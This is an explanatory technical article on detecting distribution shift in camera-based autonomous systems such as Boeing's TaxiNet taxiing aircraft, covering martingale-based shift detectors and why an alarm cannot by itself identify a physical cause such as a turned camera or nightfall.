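# Detecting and explaining distribution shift in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

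## What is a distribution shift, and what would count as explaining one?

A distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution that a system's data come from. The usual guarantees of machine learning hold only when a model's training data and the new data it is used on come from the same distribution. An autonomous vehicle eventually encounters data from a different distribution, because its cameras age, the weather changes, or its operator sends it somewhere new. Engineers therefore add monitors, which are programs that run alongside the vehicle's software and raise an alarm when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

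Alarms for distribution shift seldom identify the cause. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning software, notes that statistical tests can show that a distribution has changed while giving little information about why, and that poorly explained alerts add to alert fatigue. The cause matters because it determines the repair. For example, a mechanic can fix a loose camera, but a model that encounters an unfamiliar airport needs new training data.

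### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Much of the research on this problem uses one test case, TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing faces forward along the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline's. A hand-coded controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) states that the safety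 objective behind such limits is to avoid running off the side of the runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) analyses a version in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls at 5 metres per second down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. The steering angle is −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, where *p* is the estimated cross-track error and *θ* the estimated heading error. The flight simulator X-Plane 11 supplies the images and the true values of both errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses the example, with the same two outputs but a small wheeled robot instead of the aircraft.

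TaxiNet fails often enough to be a useful test case. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 runs with random starting positions, weather and daylight hours. A run succeeded if the aircraft got within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stayed there. The aircraft succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, trained a version on morning images alone. In the simulator, it consistently failed after about 6:20 in the evening, and also when they set the camera slightly askew, as a knock might. Their shift detector raised the same kind of alarm for both changes.

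### Why one odd image is not a shift

Suppose that glare washes out the runway in a single camera frame. The frame is an anomaly, meaning one unusual input or event. It may also be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those the model was trained on, though Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally accepted precise definition. But one frame is not enough to establish a distribution shift. The original distribution may produce such a frame once in every few thousand, and a single sample can't show whether it is a rare draw from that distribution or a common draw from a new one. Luo and colleagues make this argument to distinguish their task from anomaly detection.

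Further frames from the same run add little evidence. If the sun is in the lens now, it will probably be there a second later, so thirty frames with glare are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty. Luo and colleagues therefore treat each taxi run as the unit and draw one image at random from it. Sinha and colleagues describe a related problem. A training set mixes the weather of many trips, but a single trip usually has only one kind of weather, so even a normal trip looks unlike the training set.

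Online tests define "no shift" as exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the samples is equally probable. They accumulate evidence against this hypothesis, often with a test martingale, a running score that starts at 1 and is unlikely ever to grow large if the hypothesis is true.

A shift can also happen without any unusual images. If fog becomes three times as common at an airport, the distribution has changed, even though every foggy image may closely resemble images in the training set. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data streams, gives a definition that covers this case. It says that a stream drifts exactly when the content of a sample and the time of its arrival are statistically dependent. In practice, a shift is also always measured against a reference period. Evening images are a shift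 from a training set of morning images, but a year of round-the-clock operation would not be a shift merely because it includes nights if the training set covered all hours in the same proportions.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The standard terms classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Here, *x* is the camera image and *y* is the true cross-track and heading errors when the image is taken.

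In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*), the relation of correct outputs to inputs, stays the same. A typical example is dusk, when the images darken but any given image still corresponds to the same position on the runway.

In a label shift, the distribution of correct outputs *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. For example, a steady crosswind might push the aircraft left of the centreline more often than in training, but the view from two metres left would be the same as before.

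In a concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. Suppose a ground vehicle bumps the camera and turns it three degrees to one side. The camera is now miscalibrated, meaning its real mounting position differs from the one the software assumes. An image that used to go with a heading error of zero now goes with an error of three degrees. If the network's heading estimate is wrong by those three degrees and its cross-track estimate is right, the steering rule above, with angles in degrees, gives zero when 0.74*p* and 0.44 × 3 cancel. The aircraft then settles into a straight line about 1.8 metres from the centreline, beyond Boeing's limit.

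Other authors classify shifts differently. Hinder and colleagues report the names "virtual drift" for a change in *p*(*x*) and "real drift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, recognise two categories, covariate shift and semantic shift, the second of which involves a change in the labels. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, group label and concept shift under semantic shift, where they also list a change in camera angle.

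None of these terms identifies a physical cause. Nightfall, a dirty lens and a rotated camera all change *p*(*x*). A monitor that receives only images has evidence only about *p*(*x*), so all three can look like covariate shift, even though rotating the camera also changes the relation between image and position. The crosswind changes the images too, because it moves the centreline to a different part of the frame. Distinguishing covariate from concept shift requires true positions, and an aircraft that had those continuously would have little need for the network. Even if true positions showed that the shift was purely covariate, the cause could still be either nightfall or a dirty lens.

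A single cause can also produce more than one kind of shift. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a new airport, which looks different and has a runway of a different width, so both the images and the typical deviations from the centreline change. They expect a degraded sensor to change only the images. That is reasonable for slight graininess, but images bad enough to disrupt the steering will change the deviations too.

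### Sources of shift and the edge of the design domain

Hodge and colleagues come closer to physical causes in their review, written for engineers who must argue that an autonomous system is safe. They trace covariate shift to several sources. One is a hardware or software fault, such as a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, or a module that outputs Celsius when another expects Fahrenheit. Another is environmental change, such as more rain or fog than the designers anticipated. A third is sampling bias, where the training data over-represented some conditions and missed others, so shift can occur even if the world hasn't changed. They also include a deliberate switch of operating domain, as when an owner imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

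The list is useful for deciding whom to call, but its entries overlap. Luo and colleagues' aircraft failed in the evening both because the light had faded, which is environmental change, and because its training images all came from the morning, which is sampling bias. Which description an engineer prefers depends on whether anyone meant the aircraft to taxi in the evening.

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. It comes from the car industry, and according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), aviation has also adopted it.

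Hodge and colleagues distinguish between leaving the ODD and leaving the training data. They describe the ODD as a region within all the situations the system could meet, and the model as covering only part of that region, with holes where training went wrong. For a European car's sign reader, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign with too few training images lies inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet veered off the runway around 1,450 metres along it, where a second runway crosses and the markings disappear. Like the rare European sign, runway intersections belong inside any sensible ODD because they are an ordinary part of airports, so the remedy is better training. If the ODD excludes snow-covered runways, however, the safety argument no longer applies on one, and the aircraft should not be taxiing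 there on the network's estimates.

An alarm based on images does not make this distinction. The ODD specifies conditions such as visibility, place and hour, whereas the detector's boundary encloses its training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based landing, observes that the two kinds of boundary do not always align. The knocked camera raises a further problem, because definitions of the ODD differ. The standard definition's examples all concern the world outside the vehicle, and by those examples an aircraft with a crooked camera on a clear morning is well within its ODD. Hodge and colleagues let the description of the system help define the ODD, and on that reading the aircraft is outside it.

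Inputs outside the training data are not always dangerous, and Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "out of distribution" with "unsafe". For example, when Fremont and colleagues superimposed a tyre mark on the runway, this had a negligible effect on TaxiNet's performance.

### From detection to cause

Hinder and colleagues treat detecting a drift, locating it and explaining it as separate tasks. By locating, they mean finding which data samples are affected. They note that this is uninformative when a sensor degrades, because every later sample is affected. For a vehicle, it is more useful to know which sensor, component or feature shows the change. Identifying the kind of shift as well makes four levels of diagnosis. The table gives a report that a monitor could truthfully issue at each level for the aircraft with the knocked camera.

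| Rung | Truthful report | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Images from recent taxi runs differ from the reference images by more than chance readily explains." | Where the change lies |
| Localisation | "The change is in the right-wing camera's images; readings from the other sensors look as before." | Whether the camera changed or the scene in front of it |
| Kind of shift | "The images have changed, and similar images now go with different heading errors." | Whether the mount, the lens or the image-processing software is responsible |
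| Physical cause | "The right-wing camera has turned about three degrees on its mount." | How it happened |

At nightfall, the first two reports could be the same word for word, but the third would differ if the monitor had true headings to compare with. The rungs also need not come in order, since a light sensor on the fuselage might identify nightfall without anyone working out the kind of shift.

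Fremont and colleagues show what kind of evidence would justify the last report, although they were explaining failures in a simulator and not a shift in service. TaxiNet performed badly between two and three in the afternoon under clear skies, even though the runway was bright and the system did very well at noon. The team compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and that clouds make it much fainter. The shadow was only a hypothesis, since the sun's angle, the brightness and the shadow all change together over an afternoon. So they repeated the runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, and the erratic performance disappeared. In a separate test, they replaced the network's estimates with the true values and reran the failures they had found. The aircraft now met its requirement every time, which showed that the fault was in the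 network, not the controller. That test located the fault but didn't explain it, whereas the shadow test identified a cause by changing one generative factor (a property of the scene or sensor that shapes the image) and leaving the others alone.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal standard. Each quantity in a system arises from its direct causes through some mechanism, and attributing a shift means finding the mechanism that changed. In the aircraft example, if the images darken as the sun sinks and the usual relation between sun height and image brightness still holds, the sun explains the change and the camera is not at fault. If the images change while light, weather and location stay the same, the camera is suspect. Leest and colleagues designed their scheme for business software, using the example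 of a model that predicts which customers will leave, and it requires someone to draw a correct map of causes first. It also allows the result "cannot determine" when no known outside influence accounts for the shift and either an internal fault or a hidden influence could be responsible. An aircraft's monitor will sometimes have to report this result, because an aircraft on a real taxiway cannot remove a possible cause, such as its own shadow, to test its effect.

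## What does an online shift detector's alarm say?

The detector that Luo and colleagues ran on the taxiing aircraft uses recency prediction. A small neural network receives one past image and one that has just arrived, and predicts which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, the images contain no clue to their order, so the network can do no better than chance. If it keeps predicting correctly, the new images must differ from the old ones in some way.

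### From a pair of images to an alarm

Before deployment, the engineers hold back a random sample of the stored images and sort the rest into an older set and a more recent set. They train the network, a classifier, on shuffled pairs with one image from each of these two sets. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording times supply the right answers. After each taxi run, the monitor then goes through the same cycle:

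1. It draws one image at random from the run and pairs it with a random held-back image.
2. The classifier picks the image that it takes to be newer.
3. The monitor updates a running score, which rises after a right pick and falls after a wrong one.
4. If the score has reached 100, the monitor raises an alarm.
5. If not, the new image joins the more recent set, and the classifier trains a little further before the next run.

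The classifier makes its choice before it trains on the new image, so it can't have memorized the answer. Retraining lets the monitor respond to changes that nobody foresaw. A classifier trained on images from an untilted camera hasn't learned that a tilted horizon marks an image as new, but it can learn this once the recent set includes a few tilted images. Each update took under two seconds on a laptop.

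### Why an unchanged world forces 50% accuracy

If the images are exchangeable, then for any two images A and B, "A came first" and "B came first" are equally probable. A classifier that guesses their order receives the same two images in both cases, so it gives the same answer. That answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the classifier is right with probability exactly one half. This is true however the classifier works and however well it was trained.

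### The score and the threshold

After *n* runs with *S* right picks, the score is *M* = e^*S* / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*. (Luo and colleagues set *t* = 1 in the general formula, where *t* controls how strongly the score reacts to each pick.) A right pick multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so when right and wrong picks are equally probable, the expected next score equals the present one, which makes the score a martingale. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), a review of such tests, describes the score as the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

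By Doob's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most 1/*C* of ever reaching a threshold *C*. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, that outcome alone would push the expected capital above 1. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% over the whole deployment, however long it lasts.

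Twelve right picks in a row bring the score to about 95 and a thirteenth brings it to about 139, so the earliest possible alarm comes at the thirteenth run. The probability of guessing right thirteen times in a row is 1 in 8,192. One wrong pick delays the earliest possible alarm to the fifteenth run.

The guarantee requires each pick to be right with probability one half given all the earlier picks, but the proof in Luo and colleagues assumes only that the picks are exchangeable and right half the time on average, which is too weak. If a single coin toss made every pick right or every pick wrong, the picks would meet both of the proof's conditions, yet the score would pass 100 in half of all deployments. The proof works if the monitor uses each held-back image only once, but in some of the experiments it had to reuse them because fewer than 200 were held back for 200 test images. The false-alarm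 rates below suggest that this did little harm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) discusses a similar problem in a related family of tests, where bets against a fixed reference sample can raise the score without any shift. Its betting rule applies a penalty to every bet to prevent this.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is at most 1%. If only one deployment in a thousand meets a shift, the detector could raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

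### Nightfall, a crooked camera and a worn docking target

For the nightfall experiment, Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxi runs between 8 am and 10 pm. The monitor's stored images came from the 639 runs before 5 pm, and it then received the 361 evening runs in chronological order. They compared the monitor with a method from Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), *Retrain or not retrain*, which measures how far each new image is from the nearest stored one. One version measured the distance between raw images, and the other measured the distance between features that a pretrained network extracts from them. All three detectors raised an alarm when their score reached 100. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with no shift.

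| Detector | Mean taxi runs before alarm | Mean time of alarm | Nightfall missed (of 100 trials) | False alarms (of 300 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 5:12 pm | 0 | 2 |
| Nearest distance, raw images | 161.18 | 7:25 pm | 34 | 2 |
| Nearest distance, network features | 37.44 | 5:30 pm | 1 | 1 |

TaxiNet began failing at about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised its alarm more than an hour before that, and the raw-image version typically raised its alarm an hour after. A mean of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the classifier was almost always right, even though images from just after five look much like afternoon images to a person. It probably had an advantage because the stored images ran from morning into afternoon, so it had already learned from the training pairs what a later hour looks like.

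The clock times make all three detectors look faster than they would be on a single aircraft. The simulated evening has a taxi run about every 50 seconds, whereas an aircraft that taxis four times a day would need more than three days to complete 13 runs. Luo and colleagues envision a fleet whose aircraft all contribute runs to the same monitor.

They also steered the aircraft using its true position instead of TaxiNet's estimates when generating the monitor's images. Otherwise the aircraft might have left the runway, and the monitor could have responded to hangars filling the frame instead of the fading light. In service, the images would reflect both the fading light and the effects of TaxiNet's steering.

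In the camera experiment, the stored images came from 200 runs at random hours with the camera straight. The monitor then received images from runs with the camera slightly turned, and it raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average. It raised no alarms in 100 trials with the camera left straight. The separate experiment without a shift had two false alarms in 300 trials, at runs 44 and 57. That is a rate of 0.67%, below the 1% limit.

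The team also tested the method on a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and uses a camera to steer towards a spacecraft docking target. After each approach, they added a white strip to the target to imitate paint chipping off over many dockings. Recency prediction raised its alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30. Neither nearest-distance detector raised an alarm before the failure. The test covered only one sequence of episodes with one kind of damage, so it shows that an early warning is possible on real hardware but not how often to expect one.

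### The same output for every cause

The detector outputs a string of right and wrong picks, whether the shift is nightfall or a turned camera. Its score depends only on the number of each, so the time of the first alarm is enough to reconstruct the tally. A first alarm at step 21 always means 18 right picks and 3 wrong ones. The worn docking target produced that tally, and so would any aircraft whose turned camera set off the alarm at run 21, which is close to the average alarm time in the camera experiment.

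Nightfall produced fewer wrong picks than the camera turn because the classifier could tell the images apart more easily. A slower dusk or a larger camera turn could reverse the comparison. Even a false alarm looks like a weak shift. The false alarm at run 57 came after 40 right picks and 17 wrong ones, and a slight haze might have produced the same tally.

The alarm therefore supports only detection, the most basic level of diagnosis. It doesn't identify the feature that the classifier relied on. The history of picks gives some evidence about timing, since a long run of chance-level picks followed by a streak of correct ones suggests that the change came late. An engineer could compare the estimated date of the change with the maintenance log. The engineer could also look at the images, which would help with a tilted horizon but not much with a runway at 5:12 pm.

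### Separate runs and slow changes

Taking more than one image per run could break the guarantee. Suppose the monitor used all of the roughly 30 images that the simulator records in a run, and the first showed an unusual cloud. Once that image joined the recent set, the classifier could recognise the cloud in the following frames and repeatedly pick correctly, so the score could pass 100 within a single ordinary run.

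Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how much dependence between samples can increase false alarms, using time-series forecasts instead of images. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In a simulation with no shift, a test with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5% raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 trials when every forecast had fresh outcomes, but in 58 or 59 of 60 when forecasts shared outcomes. Spacing the forecasts 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee.

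Separate runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. A normal day's runs arrive in order, starting in the morning, so they would look different from a reference set that covers all hours. Luo and colleagues avoided this in the experiment without a shift by giving the runs random starting times in the morning.

The monitor is also useful mainly for gradual change. It needs at least 13 runs, so the alarm comes too late if a knock to the camera sends the aircraft off the runway on the next run. A large fleet can collect 13 runs quickly, which helps if the first few don't end in accidents. Luo and colleagues intend the alarm to inform decisions about later runs and about how to improve the system, not to trigger an emergency response within a run.

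Another weakness is that the detector reacts more slowly to shifts that come late. Before a shift, the classifier is right about half the time, and each pair of one right and one wrong pick multiplies the score by about 0.79, so the score shrinks. After 100 runs without a shift and with 50 right picks, the score is about 0.000006, and the classifier would then need 44 right picks in a row to raise an alarm. In every experiment with a shift, the shift began with the first test run or shortly afterwards, so the reported delays are close to the best case.

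Vovk and colleagues had already described this loss of sensitivity. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that for standard tests of this family, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They start a new score at every step and combine the scores, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. Liu and colleagues also use restarts, and after 4,000 to 8,000 samples without a shift, their detector found shifts two to five times faster than earlier detectors did.

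Fixing *t* at 1 also means that the score grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. A classifier that is right 55% of the time for years is strong evidence of a shift, even though its score tends to zero. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) also uses a classifier, but it adjusts the size of each bet to the classifier's record so far, so its score can grow even if the classifier is only slightly better than chance. All of these changes make alarms faster or more reliable, but the output is still one number, with no more information about the cause.

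### Earlier detectors based on strangeness

The nearest-distance detectors are conformal martingales, which date back to *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003). They replace the classifier with a measure of strangeness, which can be any rule that gives each sample a number. The detector ranks each new number among all the numbers so far. If the samples are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and the detector bets against this in the same way as before. Because new samples join the ranking, shifted samples gradually build up in it after a change, so later ones stand out less and the score can stop growing. Recency prediction avoids this by always comparing new images with held-back old ones.

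What can be inferred about the cause of an alarm depends on how the detector measures strangeness. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red. The median alarm came after 29 red wines when the measure was the distance to the nearest training wine. It came after between 55 and 720, depending on the model and measure, when strangeness was based on the model's predictions and the true quality ratings. These slower alarms are more informative. If a model still predicts well on unfamiliar inputs, its errors stay normal and there is no alarm, so an alarm is evidence that the change has affected the predictions. An alarm based on distance shows only that the inputs are far from the training inputs, not in which direction. This difference is the reason for running several martingales at once, and for using versions that weight the samples or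 condition on their labels.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied conformal martingales to camera images in a driving simulator. In one experiment, rain grew heavier than in the training images, and in one episode the car's estimate of its distance to a stopped vehicle was off by almost 11 metres and the car collided with it. In another, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving car. The detectors' scores rose in both experiments, so they didn't show whether rain or paint was the cause. They also didn't separate dangerous patterns from harmless ones, since the detectors caught the painted lines in all 105 episodes but only 69 ended in a crash. A speed-limit sign also briefly raised the score in an ordinary episode.

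These detectors work within a single drive and reacted to the rain in about a second, which recency prediction can't do. One of them uses a short sliding window to handle the dependence between frames, but the assumption behind the 1% guarantee then holds only approximately. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for values that gave a short delay.

### A detector that measures gradients

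In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) score how unfamiliar a scene is to a model that predicts where other road users will go. A large prediction error would suggest an unfamiliar scene, but the future isn't available to check against. They therefore split the recorded past in two and train an extra network component to predict the second half from the first. For each scene, they calculate the gradient of the prediction loss, which describes how the inputs to the component's last layer would have to change to reduce the error. The length of this gradient is the score.

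They tested it on Shifts, a collection of driving data whose test set adds unseen cities and new kinds of weather. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The size of the prediction error alone gave only 51%, and the best earlier method gave 56.8%. The gradient score reached 71.0%, a clear improvement, but it still ranks more than a quarter of shifted-ordinary pairs in the wrong order. The method also has no counterpart to the 1% guarantee. Because it scores each scene separately, it detects anomalies rather than shifts.

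The score is weaker evidence about the cause than the tally of right and wrong picks, because a new city, snow and an unfamiliar manoeuvre can all raise or lower the same number. When De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of Argoverse, another driving dataset, the unfamiliar scenes often scored lower than the familiar ones. They suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. A user would therefore first have to find out whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar scenes. The method also works on the recorded positions of road users, so a crooked camera would affect the score only through the errors it causes in those positions. Snow might change different components of the gradient than a new city would, but the method keeps only the gradient's length.

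## Why can one alarm fit several causes?

Information about the cause disappears at two points between the runway and the alarm. First, two different physical changes may produce the same image in the camera, and no detector can use that image to tell them apart. Second, the detector reduces whole images to one number, which discards most of what they show.

When a detector discards the information that distinguishes two causes, engineers can fix the detector. An evening runway and a crooked view of a morning runway look different, so an engineer with labelled examples of both could train a classifier to tell them apart. A general score of unfamiliarity doesn't preserve that difference. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested such scores on real photographs in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000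 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with varying shutter times, apertures and sensor sensitivities. Some photographs scored like ordinary images, and others scored like images of things the model had never learned to recognise. A high score could therefore mean either that the subject was new or that only the lighting or camera settings had changed.

The loss in the camera has no such repair, as the next two examples show.

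### A turned camera and a turned aircraft

Suppose the wing camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a knock turns it 2 degrees to the left. A distant point near the centre of the image moves right by 1,000 × tan 2°, or about 35 pixels. If the camera instead stays fixed on its mount and the whole aircraft turns 2 degrees to the left, the point moves by the same amount, because the camera has again turned 2 degrees relative to the runway.

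Where a distant point appears in the image depends only on the aircraft's angle to the runway plus the camera's angle to the aircraft. A sum of 2 degrees could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. TaxiNet was trained on images from a camera that never moved on its mount, so it outputs the whole sum as the aircraft's heading. If the camera has turned by 2 degrees, the estimate is wrong by 2 degrees. On a road vehicle, a sensor that is 1 degree off misplaces an object 100 metres away by nearly 2 metres, according to *CaLiV* (2025), a paper on calibrating vehicle sensors.

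The example ignores nearby objects, which can be used to tell a knocked camera from a turned aircraft. The best clue is the aircraft's nose, if it is in view, because it shifts in the image when the camera is knocked but stays in place when the whole aircraft turns. Nearby runway markings are a weaker clue. When an aircraft turns about its centre, a camera 5 metres out on the wing also moves about 17 centimetres forwards or backwards. This movement can shift markings 10 metres away by a few extra pixels, but it has almost no effect on the horizon.

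A monitor can use these clues only if they appear in the image it receives. *VeriX* (2022), which applies a neural-network explanation method to aircraft taxiing, describes a preprocessing step that crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose. A monitor that receives only the cropped image lacks the best evidence about the camera.

### A darker scene and a shorter exposure

Brightness raises the same problem. Bergmann, Wang and Cremers (2017), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Auto Exposure Video for Realtime Visual Odometry*, give the value of a pixel as

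*O* = *f*(*e* × *V* × *L*)

*L* is the light that a point in the scene sends towards the camera, *V* is the fraction of that light the lens passes at the point's position in the image, *e* is the exposure time, and *f* is the curve the camera uses to convert collected light into a pixel value. Light and exposure time affect the pixel value only through their product, so halving the light has the same effect on every pixel as halving the exposure time.

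A video doesn't fully solve this. Bergmann and colleagues describe a further ambiguity when *f* is unknown. Squaring *e*, *V* and *L* leaves every pixel value unchanged if *f* is also changed to take a square root first. The same footage could therefore come from two frames whose exposure times differ by a factor of 2 or by a factor of 4. The team resolves this by requiring *f* to pass through a chosen point. Their method also assumes that each scene point is equally bright in every frame, so it attributes any overall darkening to the camera. That assumption is reasonable over a few seconds but would be wrong over a whole evening.

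The example ignores light sources other than the sun. Suppose a vehicle's headlight is ten times as bright as the tarmac at noon. If daylight falls by half, the headlight becomes twenty times as bright as the tarmac, but if the exposure time halves, the ratio stays at ten. Motion blur can also distinguish dusk from a shorter exposure. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure and 2.5 centimetres during a 5-millisecond one, so nearby markings look sharper when the exposure shortens but not when daylight fades.

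Sensor noise helps identify the cause only in some cases. Halving either the light or the exposure time halves the number of photons the sensor collects, so both changes produce the same graininess from having few photons. But cameras can also adjust brightness through ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, and Baek and colleagues note that a higher ISO may add noise. An evening image brightened this way to its noon level may therefore look normal in brightness but grainy.

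Preprocessing can also remove these clues. In the version of TaxiNet in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and shifts their values so that the average is always 0.5. The shift removes the overall brightness, and the shrinking removes most blur and grain. A darker image then differs from a normal one mainly in its lower contrast, which haze could also cause.

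### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

Bayes' rule describes how evidence *E* changes the relative probability of two causes, *A* and *B*:

P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

The last fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each cause. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Computing something from the images doesn't help if two causes produce the same images with the same probabilities, because they then also produce the same scores, features and classifier outputs with the same probabilities. A related limit applies to image encodings that a network learns without labels, since unlabelled images alone don't guarantee that the encoding separates the factors behind them.

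Suppose that in an airline's records, fading daylight caused 95 of every 100 darkened images and an exposure fault caused the other 5. The prior odds are then 19 to 1 in favor of fading daylight. If a monitor has an 80% probability of raising an alarm under either cause, the odds are still 19 to 1 after an alarm. A thousand more dark images would not change the odds either if both causes produce such images equally often.

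An engineer then measures the motion blur and finds it unusually short. Suppose this happens in 90% of exposure faults and, through measurement error, on 3% of evenings. Out of 100 cases, 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 faults and 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 evenings would give this reading. The probability of a fault therefore rises from 5% to 4.5 / (4.5 + 2.85), or about 61%, so even a good clue leaves considerable doubt when the cause it points to is rare.

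Exact ties between causes are probably uncommon on real runways. The detector that Luo and colleagues tested reacted sooner to nightfall than to the turned camera, so even the time of the alarm can slightly shift the odds of one cause over another. When the difference is slight, more data helps, but slowly. If each independent image multiplies the odds by 1.02, it takes 233 images to multiply them by 100. In an exact tie, each image multiplies the odds by 1, so more images don't help.

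### What can break a tie

The table lists five kinds of additional information and applies each to the two examples.

| Tie-breaker | Turned camera or turned aircraft? | Darker scene or shorter exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Second measurement | Heading from another sensor | Exposure time reported by the camera, or a separate light sensor |
| Assumption about what can change | On a long straight run, the aircraft points along the runway on average | Daylight stays constant for a few seconds |
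| Prior frequencies | Small heading errors occur on every run, knocked cameras rarely | Dusk comes every day, exposure faults rarely |
| Time course | A turned aircraft drifts sideways | Dusk is gradual, while a changed setting acts at once |
| Deliberate test | Steer until the view looks straight and check for drift | Set a known exposure time, or switch on a light |

In the rotation example, a few seconds of motion can show whether the aircraft or the camera has turned. The equations of motion in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* imply that an aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees away from the runway's direction moves sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. If the images show a steady heading error of 2 degrees but the distance from the centreline stays constant, a turned camera is the more likely cause. TaxiNet's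 steering rule would leave an aircraft with a camera turned by 2 degrees in this state, about 1.2 metres from the centreline, which is still within Boeing's limit. Detecting the missing drift requires a sequence of images, but recency prediction draws only one image from each run.

Timing is weaker evidence of the cause when it only shows whether a change was sudden or gradual, because sensor faults and changes in lighting can each be either. A sensor can move suddenly when something knocks it, or over weeks as a bolt loosens. A runway can darken slowly at dusk, or in seconds when a cloud passes over.

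Calibration methods often depend on assumptions. In *SensorX2car*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to find the vanishing point and the horizon in an image, which gives the camera's angle to the road. To get the camera's angle to the car, they assume that the car points along the road when it drives straight, and they use only stretches where the estimates stay steady. They acknowledge that such assumptions introduce errors. For example, a car with a misaligned rear axle points slightly away from its direction of travel, and with this method that angle would be mistaken for a misaligned camera.

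An assumption can also rule out the cause that a monitor is meant to detect. *PPISP* (Deutsch, Moënne-Loccoz and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs while estimating the camera's settings. Because brightness could come from either the scene or the camera, it penalises average exposure corrections that differ from zero. The estimated exposures closely matched the camera's records, but only after they were rescaled and shifted to fit. This is good enough for making a consistent picture, but a monitor with the same penalty would tend to miss a camera that darkened every image equally.

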